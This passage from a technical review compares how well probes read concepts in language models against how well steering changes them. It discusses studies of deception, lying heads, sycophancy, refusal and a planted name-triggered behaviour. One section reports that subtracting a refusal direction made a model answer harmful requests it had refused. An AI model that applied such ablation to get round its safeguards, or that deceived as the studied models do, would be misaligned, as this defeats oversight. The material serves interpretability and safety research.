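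For honest traces, the sentence had to lower the rate by more than 0.3. The opposite patterns in the first and last rows may partly reflect the models' starting rates. If 80% of continuations are deceptive before the reasoning begins, no sentence can raise the rate by 0.3 unless the rate first falls, but a sentence in an honest trace still has room to lower it by that much. In other traces, the rate may have risen gradually over several sentences, so no single sentence marks the decision.

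Merrill and Srivastava then patched attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, throughout the commitment sentence. They replaced the heads' activations with those from an honest continuation of the same reasoning, and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They used only the card game to select which heads to patch, between 0.8% and 8.3% of the heads in each model. In the other four scenarios, patching these heads reduced the deceptive sentence's probability per token by 31% to 77%. Patching random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. In that model, adding an average deceptive-minus-honest direction taken from unrelated traces also reduced it by 51%, compared with 77% for the honest patch. Some of the effect in GPT-OSS-20B evidently came from disturbing sensitive heads, regardless of what the patch contained.

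Making a deceptive sentence less likely does not guarantee less deception, since the model could tell the same lie in other words. Merrill and Srivastava also steered R1-Distill Qwen-7B for 50 tokens, starting just before it committed to deceiving, and then let it finish without steering. The deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9% across 50 starting points. They regard this drop as a lower bound on the effect of steering, because the model could still commit to deceiving after the steering stopped.

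## Experiments that read and intervene in the same model

A probing result from one model and a steering result from another may disagree only because the models differ. Six studies from 2026 avoid this problem by reading a concept from a model's activations and intervening in the same model. In most of them, the best layer or direction for reading a concept is not the best one for changing behaviour. But some of the gaps are small, and others depend on how strongly the researchers intervened or how they scored the output.

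### Deception, sycophancy and high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B

For sycophancy and high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layers for detection (19 and 20) came well after the best block for steering (6–10). They used the mean difference in both searches, so different kinds of direction can't explain the gaps.

The way they scored steering may still have favoured early layers. They added the push only to the transcript's tokens and read the model's yes-or-no verdict at the last token of the prompt, so attention had to carry the push from the transcript to that token. After layer 20, at most a dozen layers remain in which this can happen, and attention may already have copied the information used for the verdict out of the transcript. A probe at layer 20 doesn't depend on later layers because it reads the activations directly.

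Bajwa and Poesio suggest that detection peaks later for more complex behaviours. Their deception probes read a median of six tokens per example, and their high-stakes probes read 58. Recognising sycophancy requires comparing the reply with the truth of the user's claim. Three behaviours are too few to test this idea. The choice of measure may also matter. McKenzie and colleagues used the same high-stakes training data but chose a layer at 39% of the network's depth, compared with 62.5% for Bajwa and Poesio. They also used a larger model and ranked layers by the accuracy of a logistic regression probe, whereas Bajwa and Poesio used the AUROC of the mean difference.

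Bajwa and Poesio also compared three ways of finding a direction: the mean difference, logistic regression, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows their results on unfamiliar data. The last three columns give the normalised effect of steering on the model's verdict about a transcript, where 1 means that steering closes the whole gap.

| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Steering with mean difference | Steering with logistic regression | Steering with attention probe |
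|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference at the last token | 0.879 | −0.92 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression worked best for detection and the mean difference worked best for steering, the same pattern earlier studies had found for truthfulness. For sycophancy, a mean difference worked best for detection and the attention probe worked best for steering.

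Much of this reversal probably comes from the sycophancy data. In each example, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief and the assistant replies in one sentence, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany." The candid reply is identical except that it ends in "Kyrgyzstan". Averaging over the whole reply mixes the one informative word with many uninformative ones. The attention probe can learn which tokens to weight most, and in one example it gave the answer word 38% of the weight. The last token also works well because it comes just after the answer word. But Bajwa and Poesio steered only with token-averaged versions of the mean difference and logistic regression, so they never steered with the direction that detected sycophancy best. The reversal may therefore depend more on which tokens they averaged than on how they computed the direction.

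The mean difference also had an advantage because its pushes were stronger. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each push so that a setting of 1, the setting used in the table, would move the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. Only a push along the mean difference can do this. A push along another direction can at most close the gap as measured along that direction. If the cosine between that direction and the mean difference is c, the push is c times as long as the mean difference and moves the activation only c² of the way along the mean difference. With a cosine of 0.5, the push would be half as long and cover a quarter of the distance. The effects on the model's writing fit this explanation. At a setting of 2 on high-stakes conversations, the mean difference lowered coherence from 6.2 to 3.9 out of 10, while logistic regression lowered it only to 6.0.

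The verdict on a transcript can also differ sharply from what the model writes. When Bajwa and Poesio steered sycophancy with the mean difference at a setting of 1, the verdict moved away from sycophancy. But in the model's replies, as graded by Claude Haiku 4.5, sycophancy rose from 1.0 to 9.4 out of 10 and coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2. At a setting of 2, the verdict moved towards sycophancy by 0.40, but the replies received the lowest possible coherence score. The total push was probably larger than the setting suggests, because they added a full push at each of five neighbouring layers and the effect of each push carries forward to later layers. They chose the steering layers based on the verdict, so a search based on written replies might have picked different ones.

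### Attention heads that make a model lie

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, looked for the components that cause lying, also mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model true and false statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. At every layer, they computed the mean difference between true and false statements under each instruction, then took the cosine between the two directions.

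The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, began to diverge around layer 9, and were almost opposite by the late layers. Linear probes could separate true from false statements under both instructions, so someone who looked only at probe accuracy within each instruction could miss the change.

To find its cause, Yang and colleagues patched attention heads. They replaced a head's activation in an honest run with its average over lying runs, using 20 lying instructions with up to 100 statements each. Most heads had little or no effect alone, but a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. They then patched up to 30 of the most influential heads together and measured how far the model's preference between "True" and "False" shifted and how far the truth direction rotated. Both rose as they added heads, while patching the same number of random heads changed almost nothing.

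The heads that cause lying therefore also rotate the truth direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two effects have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation produces the lie.

The link may be even less surprising than that, because a change of answer could produce the rotation by itself. Suppose that each activation contains one component for whether the statement is true, of size a along a direction u, and another for the answer the model is about to give, of size b along a direction v. Let u and v have length 1 and be at right angles. An honest model answers "True" to true statements, so its mean difference is proportional to au + bv. A lying model answers "False" to them, which reverses the second component and gives au − bv. The cosine between the two is:

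cos = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

In early layers, before the model has selected an answer, b is 0 and the cosine is 1. When b equals a, the cosine is 0, and as b grows further, the cosine approaches −1. In this example, the cosine changes because the answer becomes a larger part of the activation, while the direction that represents truth stays fixed. Any head that flips the answer will also turn the measured direction.

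The left–right direction rotated in the same way when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint, which fits this account because the task involves no lying. The existing data could distinguish the two explanations by comparing true statements in the honest condition with false statements in the lying condition. Both lead to the answer "True", so the comparison would cancel the answer component. If the resulting truth direction still rotated across layers, the model would be changing more than its answer.

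Yang and colleagues also examined runs in which the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. These failed lies looked like successful ones along the mean difference between honest and lying runs. A probe on that direction would therefore detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeyed it. A classifier that used three directions across all layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy (chance is 33%), or 77% with unfamiliar instructions.

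### Vision layers chosen by angle

In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) used a distance measure to select layers, then tested those layers by steering Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images and text. For 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs, they compared the average angle between a safe and an unsafe activation with the average angle within each class. In the part of the model that processes images, layers 7–10 and 18–22 stood out.

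They then changed each image token's component along the mean difference between unsafe and safe inputs:

h′ = h + α(h·e)e

Here e is the mean difference scaled to length 1, so the component becomes 1 + α times its original size. The table gives the percentages of unsafe and of safe inputs that the model refused. Steering in the later region covered only layers 18–20.

| α | Layers 7–10: unsafe | Layers 7–10: safe | Layers 18–20: unsafe | Layers 18–20: safe |
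|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 96 | 88 | 84 | 20 |
| −2 | 82 | 30 | 82 | 26 |
| 0 (no steering) | 84 | 32 | 84 | 32 |
| 1 | 94 | 60 | 82 | 32 |
| 2 | 70 | 44 | 84 | 38 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 80 | 66 |

At layer 20, the two classes were clearly separated along the mean difference, yet steering layers 18–20 barely changed how often the model refused unsafe inputs. Karamat and colleagues conclude that separability does not imply control. The contrast with layers 7–10 supports this, but steering the later layers did change how often the model refused safe inputs. With α = 4, these refusals rose from 32% to 66%. With α = −4, they fell to 20%, so the model distinguished the two classes better than it did without steering.

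The results for layers 7–10 are also hard to interpret as control over a concept of harm. Setting α to −2 reverses the component in every image token, but neither refusal rate moved by more than two percentage points. If refusals depended on the sign of this component, reversing it should have changed many of the model's decisions. The strongest settings moved both rates together, to 6% and 8% or to 96% and 88%, so the model almost stopped distinguishing safe from unsafe inputs. A general disruption of image processing could have the same effect. Steering equally strongly along random directions would help rule this out.

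The same α may also change activations more in one region than in another, because it multiplies whatever component is already present, including any part that safe and unsafe inputs share. Multiplying whole activations gave a different result in the later region. When Karamat and colleagues scaled layers 18–22 by 1.15, refusals rose from 72% to 96% for unsafe inputs and from 26% to 91% for safe ones. Those layers can clearly affect refusal, though not mainly along the mean difference. The unsteered refusal rates also differed between the two experiments (72% and 84% for unsafe inputs), so changes of around ten points are weak evidence.

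They also measured angles in a second model, InternVL2.5-4B, and found a broadly similar profile, but with peaks at different layers. They did not steer that model, so the evidence that angle and control diverge comes only from Qwen.

### Why reading and steering prefer different directions

The comparisons so far set the strength of each push in different ways, which makes it hard to tell a better direction from a stronger push. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by setting the strength for each direction so that all of them had the same small side effect. They measured the side effect on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering.

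The truthfulness score was how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the right answer and the best wrong one. The sentiment score was the odds of positive words such as "great" against negative words such as "awful" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Within the regularised family of directions, probing worked best near λ = τ, but steering worked best between λ = 10τ and λ = 316τ, where the directions are much closer to the mean difference. Steering with the λ = τ direction changed truthfulness only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did.

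The comparison was repeated at ten depths in three models for both concepts, giving 60 combinations. In 59 of them, steering favoured directions nearer the mean difference than probing did. A combination counted only if the whole range of directions that steered about equally well lay at or beyond the corresponding range for probing, with at least one end strictly beyond it. In 55 combinations, the two ranges did not overlap. The one combination that did not count was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where adding the mean difference slightly reduced truthfulness, so there was hardly any steering to compare.

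The 60 combinations are not independent tests, because they come from only three models and two datasets, and neighbouring layers behave alike. The sweep also used a coarse grid of six directions. Still, the result held in separate checks at one layer per model. It also held for side-effect budgets from a quarter to four times the original, and in all four cases where Sadeghi and Becker could test rotating the activation instead of adding to it.

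An identity from statistics helps to explain the pattern. For classes of equal size, multiplying the total covariance S = Σ + ΔΔᵀ/4 by the Fisher direction w = Σ⁻¹Δ gives:

Sw = ΣΣ⁻¹Δ + Δ(Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ)/4 = (1 + D²/4)Δ

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes. The vector Sw contains the covariance of each activation entry with the probe's score. Examples with higher scores therefore have activations shifted, on average, along the mean difference, even though the probe's weights point in a different direction.

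In the toy example of harmful and harmless requests, the mean difference was (3, 2) and the Fisher direction was (11, −1). S has 3.25 and 17 on the diagonal and 3.5 elsewhere, so multiplying it by (11, −1) gives (32.25, 21.5), which is 10.75 times the mean difference. Steering with the probe's weights, (11, −1), would raise the first entry and lower the second, even though harmful requests have higher values on both on average.

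The identity involves only recorded activations, so it can't by itself show which direction steers better, which depends on how later layers respond. If later layers weighted activations exactly as the probe does, the most effective push of a given length would be along the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker's measurements suggest that later layers respond quite differently. The direction at λ = τ caused smaller side effects for its length than the mean difference did, so the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, but this longer push still changed truthfulness less than the mean difference did.

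Training may explain this. Later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and a concept's presence shifts those activations, on average, along the mean difference. A probe gains accuracy by relying on directions in which those activations vary little, so later layers may never have learned to respond strongly to those directions.

To test how much of the pattern this explains, Sadeghi and Becker made a prediction that assumes only movement along the mean difference matters:

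effect of w_λ / effect of Δ ≈ (push length for w_λ / push length for Δ) × cos(w_λ, Δ)

The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across 14 directions, and the predicted best region for steering was correct in all six combinations of model and concept. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For truthfulness in Gemma at λ = τ, the predicted ratio was 0.33 and the measured ratio was 0.64. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, some intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so part of their effect came from components at right angles to the mean difference.

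Those intermediate directions steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference did. But Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from longer passages of the reviews than the ones they steered. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. In all six combinations, the best directions for steering were still closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing.

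### A 26-fold gap in emotion steering

The largest reported gap between a good reading layer and a good steering layer comes from Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They studied emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose 28 layers they numbered from 0 to 27, an emotion probe did best at layer 27. They pushed the model towards joy at different layers, setting each push to 12% of the activation's length, and measured how much an emotion classifier's joy score for the generated text rose on a scale from 0 to 1:

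| Layers pushed | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

Wang and colleagues report a gap of about 26-fold between pushing four layers and pushing one (0.549 / 0.021). Going from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for a factor of about 7, and going from one layer to four accounts for a factor of 3.6. Even the factor of 7 is very uncertain. Each figure comes from 30 prompts, and the intervals for layers 18 and 27 overlap. Both intervals also include zero, and a ratio is unstable when its denominator could easily be zero.

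A larger sweep gives better evidence that the layer matters. Wang and colleagues intervened on each of the 28 layers separately, with 20 prompts and five random seeds. The effect on joy peaked at 0.194 at layer 18 and was close to zero from layer 25 on. The best layer was 17 for anger and 20 for sadness.

But layer 27 is the last layer, so no later layer can process a push there, and the failure of that push is weak evidence about probe peaks elsewhere in a network. The probe was also unusual because Wang and colleagues trained it on audio or images and tested it on text, where it identified the right one of five emotions in at most about 57% of cases. Its peak is the layer where emotion transfers best between media, and a probe trained and tested on text might peak at a different layer.

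| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Steering peak | Correlation between profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Before running the comparison, Wang and colleagues decided to count the two profiles as dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met the peak criterion but not the correlation criterion. In each model, layers that were easier to read also tended to be easier to steer.

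In MiniCPM, the probe peaked at an earlier layer than steering, the reverse of the order in the other two models. However, steering barely worked in MiniCPM. Pushing four layers towards joy changed the score by 0.022 (interval −0.064 to 0.122), so the location of its steering peak may be noise.

Wang and colleagues describe the steering peaks as an architectural invariant because all three fall between 48% and 74% of depth. Three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. They propose that steering needs a layer where the concept is already readable and enough later layers remain to process the intervention. They expressed this as a formula with two thresholds, fitted separately for each model. The formula gave the right peak in Qwen but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and nine in MiniCPM. Fitting two thresholds to match one peak is a weak test, although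 the idea would explain why the last layer of Qwen was readable but hard to steer.

### Reading through the model's own output matrix

If trained probes are a poor guide to steering, another kind of readout may be a better one. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which needs no training, and measured the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first at a given layer.

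The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and five kinds of task with one-token answers, such as continuing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". To steer towards an answer, Billa added the mean difference in activations between prompts with that answer and the other prompts, and recorded how much the answer's probability rose. Across the model's 26 layers, the rank correlation between the lens's accuracy and the steering effect was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the task.

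A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer and predicted little. The table compares the steering effects at the layers that each method would choose, for the three tasks with results for the probe:

| Task | Best possible layer | Chosen by logit lens | Chosen by trained probe | Always second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 |
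| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.066 |

The probe's scores were high at every layer, so its best layer was close to arbitrary, as in the near-perfect deception profiles. A harder test of the probe might have given a more useful profile. Selecting the layer with the logit lens worked well, but always steering at the second-to-last layer worked nearly as well and required no measurement. The logit lens method also needed a rule that excluded the last layer. Without that rule, it would have selected the last layer for geography, even though steering there had almost no effect.

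Much of the lens's success follows from how Billa scored steering. Leaving aside rescaling, the lens gives token y the score h·γ(y), where γ(y) is the token's output vector. If the lens reads the right answer well at some layer, prompts with that answer must usually have a higher h·γ(y) than other prompts. The mean difference Δ then has a positive dot product with γ(y), so adding Δ raises the same token's score directly through the residual stream. Billa measured steering by that token's probability. The two measures must therefore largely agree in late layers, where little further processing remains.

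The two measures agree partly because both rise towards the end of the network. Across all five tasks, their correlation was 0.78, which fell to 0.51 after controlling for layer number. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

The scoring didn't guarantee the results in earlier layers, because later layers could in principle have turned a change made there into the right answer. A small neural network trained to correct the lens recovered 91% of the sequence answers at layer 5, where the lens itself recovered none. But steering at layer 13 had no measurable effect on four of the five tasks and raised the arithmetic answer's probability by only 0.006. For these one-word answers, information that couldn't yet be decoded with the output matrix was also hard to steer with a mean difference.

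A more accurate readout did not better predict where steering would work. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that the output matrix can decode that layer's activations. Steering at the tuned lens's preferred layer achieved 47% of the best possible effect for sequences and 8% for analogies. Steering at the ordinary lens's preferred layer achieved 100% for both. The correction helps an observer recover the answer, but the model doesn't apply it to the steering vector.

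Billa also tested which concepts can be steered, using 24 pairs of one-word answers, such as "metal" and "wood". In five models, the correlation between the lens's best accuracy for a concept and the strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Much of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens couldn't read at any layer, which steering hardly affected. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but still at least 0.84 in the other three models. Odd and even numbers were a clear exception. The lens reached an accuracy of 0.27, but steering raised the answer's probability by only 0.006, because the mean difference hardly pointed towards the output vector for "odd".

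This evidence, like the tests of the causal inner product, applies most directly to concepts that a single output token can express, and less directly to deception or sycophancy.

### Where reading and steering agree

Billa's one safety-relevant test measured separability instead of using the logit lens, and the results closely matched the effects of steering. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa computed a refusal direction from 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. Across eight steered layers, the correlation between how well the direction separated the requests and how strongly steering changed compliance was 0.945. Subtracting the direction at layer 13, where separation was perfect, made the model answer harmful requests it had refused, while doing so at layer 0, where separation was 65%, changed nothing. However, four of the eight layers were very early and showed almost no steering effect,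 so any measure that rises with depth would have correlated well.

Reading and intervening also pointed to the same place for deception in Bajwa and Poesio's study, and at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B.

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep makes it possible to estimate how much someone would lose by steering at the best layer for probing. The last column gives the mean difference's effect at that layer as a share of its largest effect at any of the ten layers they tested:

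| Concept | Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Steering effect kept at the probing layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 10 | 73% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 16 of 32 | 14 | 94% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 24 of 48 | 21 | 68% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 28 | 75% |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 18 of 32 | 28 | 77% |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 21 of 48 | 24 | 76% |

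The layer where the probe performs best is never the layer where steering works best, but steering at the probe's best layer would have achieved at least two thirds of the largest steering effect. These fractions compare steering vectors of the same length relative to the activations. Sadeghi and Becker matched side effects between directions within a layer but set a separate limit on side effects for each layer, so adjusting for side effects across layers could change the fractions.

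Whether steering or probing peaks first depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering peaked two to four layers before probing in every model, but for sentiment it peaked three to fourteen layers after. This may be because the two concepts were scored differently. The sentiment score depended on the probabilities of 16 particular words, which steering at a late layer can raise or lower directly, as in Billa's tasks. The truthfulness score used whole answers that share no fixed vocabulary, so steering probably has to act through later layers.

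Truthfulness also remained readable late in the network, where steering had much less effect. At 62.5% of depth, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.948 to 0.961, within 0.012 of their peaks, but steering at the same layers achieved only 8% to 20% of its best effect.

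## Evidence that could decide between measures

Gaps like those between probing and steering in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep may or may not count as disagreement, depending on the definition. The strictest definition counts any difference between peak layers. Another compares whole layer profiles and counts them as disagreeing if their rank correlation is low. A more cautious definition takes every layer that scores within one standard error of the best layer for each measure, and counts a disagreement only if the two sets share no layer.

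### How much disagreement to expect by chance

Peak layers are easy to compare but often uncertain. Suppose a probe classifies 95% of 200 test examples correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015

With 200 test examples, a lead of one percentage point over another layer amounts to two examples, which is smaller than the sampling error. Testing both layers on the same examples removes some of the noise, but not enough. If two equally good layers disagreed on only two examples, one or the other would get both right half the time by chance. If the layers made independent errors, a one-point lead would need about 3,800 examples to reach two standard errors.

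At 100% accuracy the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a probe that makes no errors on 200 examples could still have a true error rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Ties between layers can change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models to track how deeply brackets were nested, and probes reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture. In a four-layer Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention, the "best" layer was 2 in some training runs and 3 in others. Removing the probe's direction eliminated 12% to 14% of the model's accuracy above chance at one of those layers and did not reduce it at the other. Jiang breaks such ties by taking the earliest layer within 0.5 points of the maximum. With 200 test examples, 0.5 points is one example, so the margin should depend on the size of the test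 set.

Two measures can also agree by chance. If each measure's peak were equally likely to fall on any layer of a 32-layer model, independently of the other, the two peaks would be within three layers of each other 21% of the time (212 of 1,024 combinations). If both peaks always fell in the middle 16 layers, this would happen 39% of the time. Close peaks in one model are therefore weak evidence that two measures locate the same thing. Close peaks in four models in a row would be much stronger evidence, since this would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time if the peaks were spread over all 32 layers.

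Rank correlation compares whole profiles, but it can be high even when their peaks are far apart. Suppose one profile rises steadily through 32 layers, and a second is identical except that layer 16 has the highest value. The peaks are 16 layers apart, but the rank correlation is 0.95. Any two measures that rise with depth will also correlate strongly, even if they have nothing else in common.

Comparing sets of near-best layers avoids both problems. In the self-harm study, Cohen's d for Llama 3.2-3B peaked at layer 14 and was only slightly lower at layer 27, where the probe did best. The drop was just over one standard error, so layer 27 falls just outside the near-best set for d, and the two measures nearly agree even though their peaks are 13 layers apart. Sets that don't overlap are good evidence that the measures disagree. Overlap may only mean that the study had too few examples, because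 small test sets make the near-best sets larger.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the two profiles' peaks by resampling their texts many times and recomputing both profiles and the gap each time. Resampling doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of text source, which also moved Henry's peaks.

### Transformers built from known programs

To find out which measure is right, researchers need networks whose workings they already know. Counting disagreements between measures isn't enough. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, so its users know which layer computes each variable.

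Even then, a variable may not have a single location. Suppose layer 2 computes a variable, only layer 5 uses it, and nothing erases it. A probe can read the variable perfectly from layer 2 to the end of the network. Patching the variable at layer 2, 3 or 4 changes the network's output, but patching it later does not, because layer 5 has already used it. Both profiles are correct, and neither peaks at a single layer.

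Compiled models are also easier to analyse than real ones because Tracr gives each variable its own subspace in every layer, whereas real models probably reuse the same dimensions for several features. A distance measure that fails when unrelated variation is large could still do well in a compiled model. *Tracr* cautions that results in compiled models may not generalise.

InterpBench is a more realistic collection of models with known circuits. Its models learn to preserve a compiled program's computation while their weights come to resemble those of ordinary models, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench into a benchmark with 84 circuits and 163 labelled components. Researchers could use such models to compare distances, probes, CKA and interventions against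 a known computation.

A partial comparison of this kind is in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced. They trained one model with a known circuit to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Each method scored the connections between the model's components, and AUROC measured how well the scores separated connections inside the circuit from those outside it:

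| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best gradient approximation to patching | 0.81 |
| Learned mask that removes connections while preserving behaviour | 0.74 |
| Similarity between one component's output and another's input | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 |

A similarity measure that uses no intervention did nearly as well as the learned mask, while exact patching did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored poorly because it needs so much compute that they used fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. These results come from one circuit. Random scores should average 0.5, so the score of 0.44 also suggests that gaps of several hundredths may be noise.

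The similarity measure did much worse on ordinary models. On the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits it found reproduced the model's behaviour slightly less well than random circuits, while the gradient methods came close to a perfect score. But nobody knows the true circuit in Llama, so the benchmark scored circuits by patching everything outside them, which favours methods designed to predict the effects of patching.

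Researchers can also test measures on networks trained to compute functions they chose. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even were less similar to each other, measured by Euclidean distance, than each was to a network that computed only simple linear features. Simple features accounted for more of the variance, so they dominated the comparison. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The stored values need not resemble the quantities they represent, even though the computation depends on those quantities.

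### The benchmark for causal variables

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a model's activations. It starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, for example that the model does addition by computing whether to carry a one. While the model processes 17 + 25, researchers replace the supposed carry variable with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the hypothesis and the chosen part of the activation are both right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of patches that produce the expected answer.

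The original methods were distributed alignment search (DAS), patching the whole activation, and learned masks that select individual entries, principal components or sparse autoencoder features. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported results for non-linear versions of DAS. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added a random baseline and a method called PSI, which trains a subspace using the model's own answers. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

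| Method | Position of the right option | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Non-linear DAS | 81 (94) | 53 (65) |
| PSI | 80 (91) | 52 (64) |
| Mask on activation entries | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |

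The benchmark doesn't compare distance measures, CKA or ordinary probes, so it can't show which of those to trust. Its ranking also partly reflects how each method was trained. DAS adjusts its directions to maximise the benchmark's score, so Mueller and colleagues find its lead unsurprising. Muratore and Mathis found that PSI and DAS performed about equally well when they had the same data and training budget.

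The benchmark provides the expected output but not the correct layer. A low score may mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't use the hypothesised algorithm, a possibility Mueller and colleagues raise for the carry variable. A high score isn't conclusive either, because several subspaces may produce the expected output, including some that the model doesn't normally use. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

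Scores also depend on the mix of test cases. *PLOT* (2026) points out that a method that finds nothing can score well if most patches are supposed to leave the answer unchanged. In MIB's tests on facts about cities, half the patches should have no effect, so a method that does nothing would score about 50%. For the country of a city in Llama, DAS averaged 58% and the mask on sparse autoencoder features averaged 50%.

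An older benchmark, CausalGym, did include mean differences and probes, and its published results put DAS far ahead. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that CausalGym's released code swapped two sets of token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. With the error corrected, mean differences and probes rose almost to the level of whole-activation patching on those tasks, though DAS still scored higher.

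### A probe that decodes perfectly and does nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested probes against exactly computable outputs. They used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on the probabilities of those states, so for any set of probabilities they could calculate the right output. They decoded the probabilities with an ordinary least-squares probe and with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, then steered with each probe's directions:

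| Method | Decoding error | Output error after steering | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decoded best by a factor of more than 30, but steering with it had almost no effect. It placed 91.5% of its squared weight on a direction with almost no variance. The data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so small samples can't explain the mismatch. The least-squares probe also decoded better on held-out sequences in a separate test, so ordinary validation would have selected the wrong direction for steering.

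Birth years in Llama-2-7B gave a similar result. Patching along the least-squares direction did no better than leaving the activation alone, while ridge regression and DAS roughly halved the error. This shows that regularised probes can find useful directions. But Emneby and colleagues used intervention results to choose the strength of the ridge penalty, so we can't tell whether decoding accuracy alone would identify the right amount of regularisation. The test also compares directions within one layer, so it doesn't show how well either kind of probe would identify the relevant layer.

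### Why a planted behaviour has no known layer

Training a behaviour into a model usually determines only what the model does, although it seems to offer a more realistic test. EleutherAI, a research organisation, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to answer questions accurately when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained a name from another. It then looked for the second behaviour with detectors trained only on examples of the model answering easy questions accurately.

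Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average AUROC, at 0.871. Local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the examples' neighbourhoods are, reached 0.846 on the same activations. The best detector that used only estimated patching effects scored 0.852. Results varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on most of them but much lower on three.

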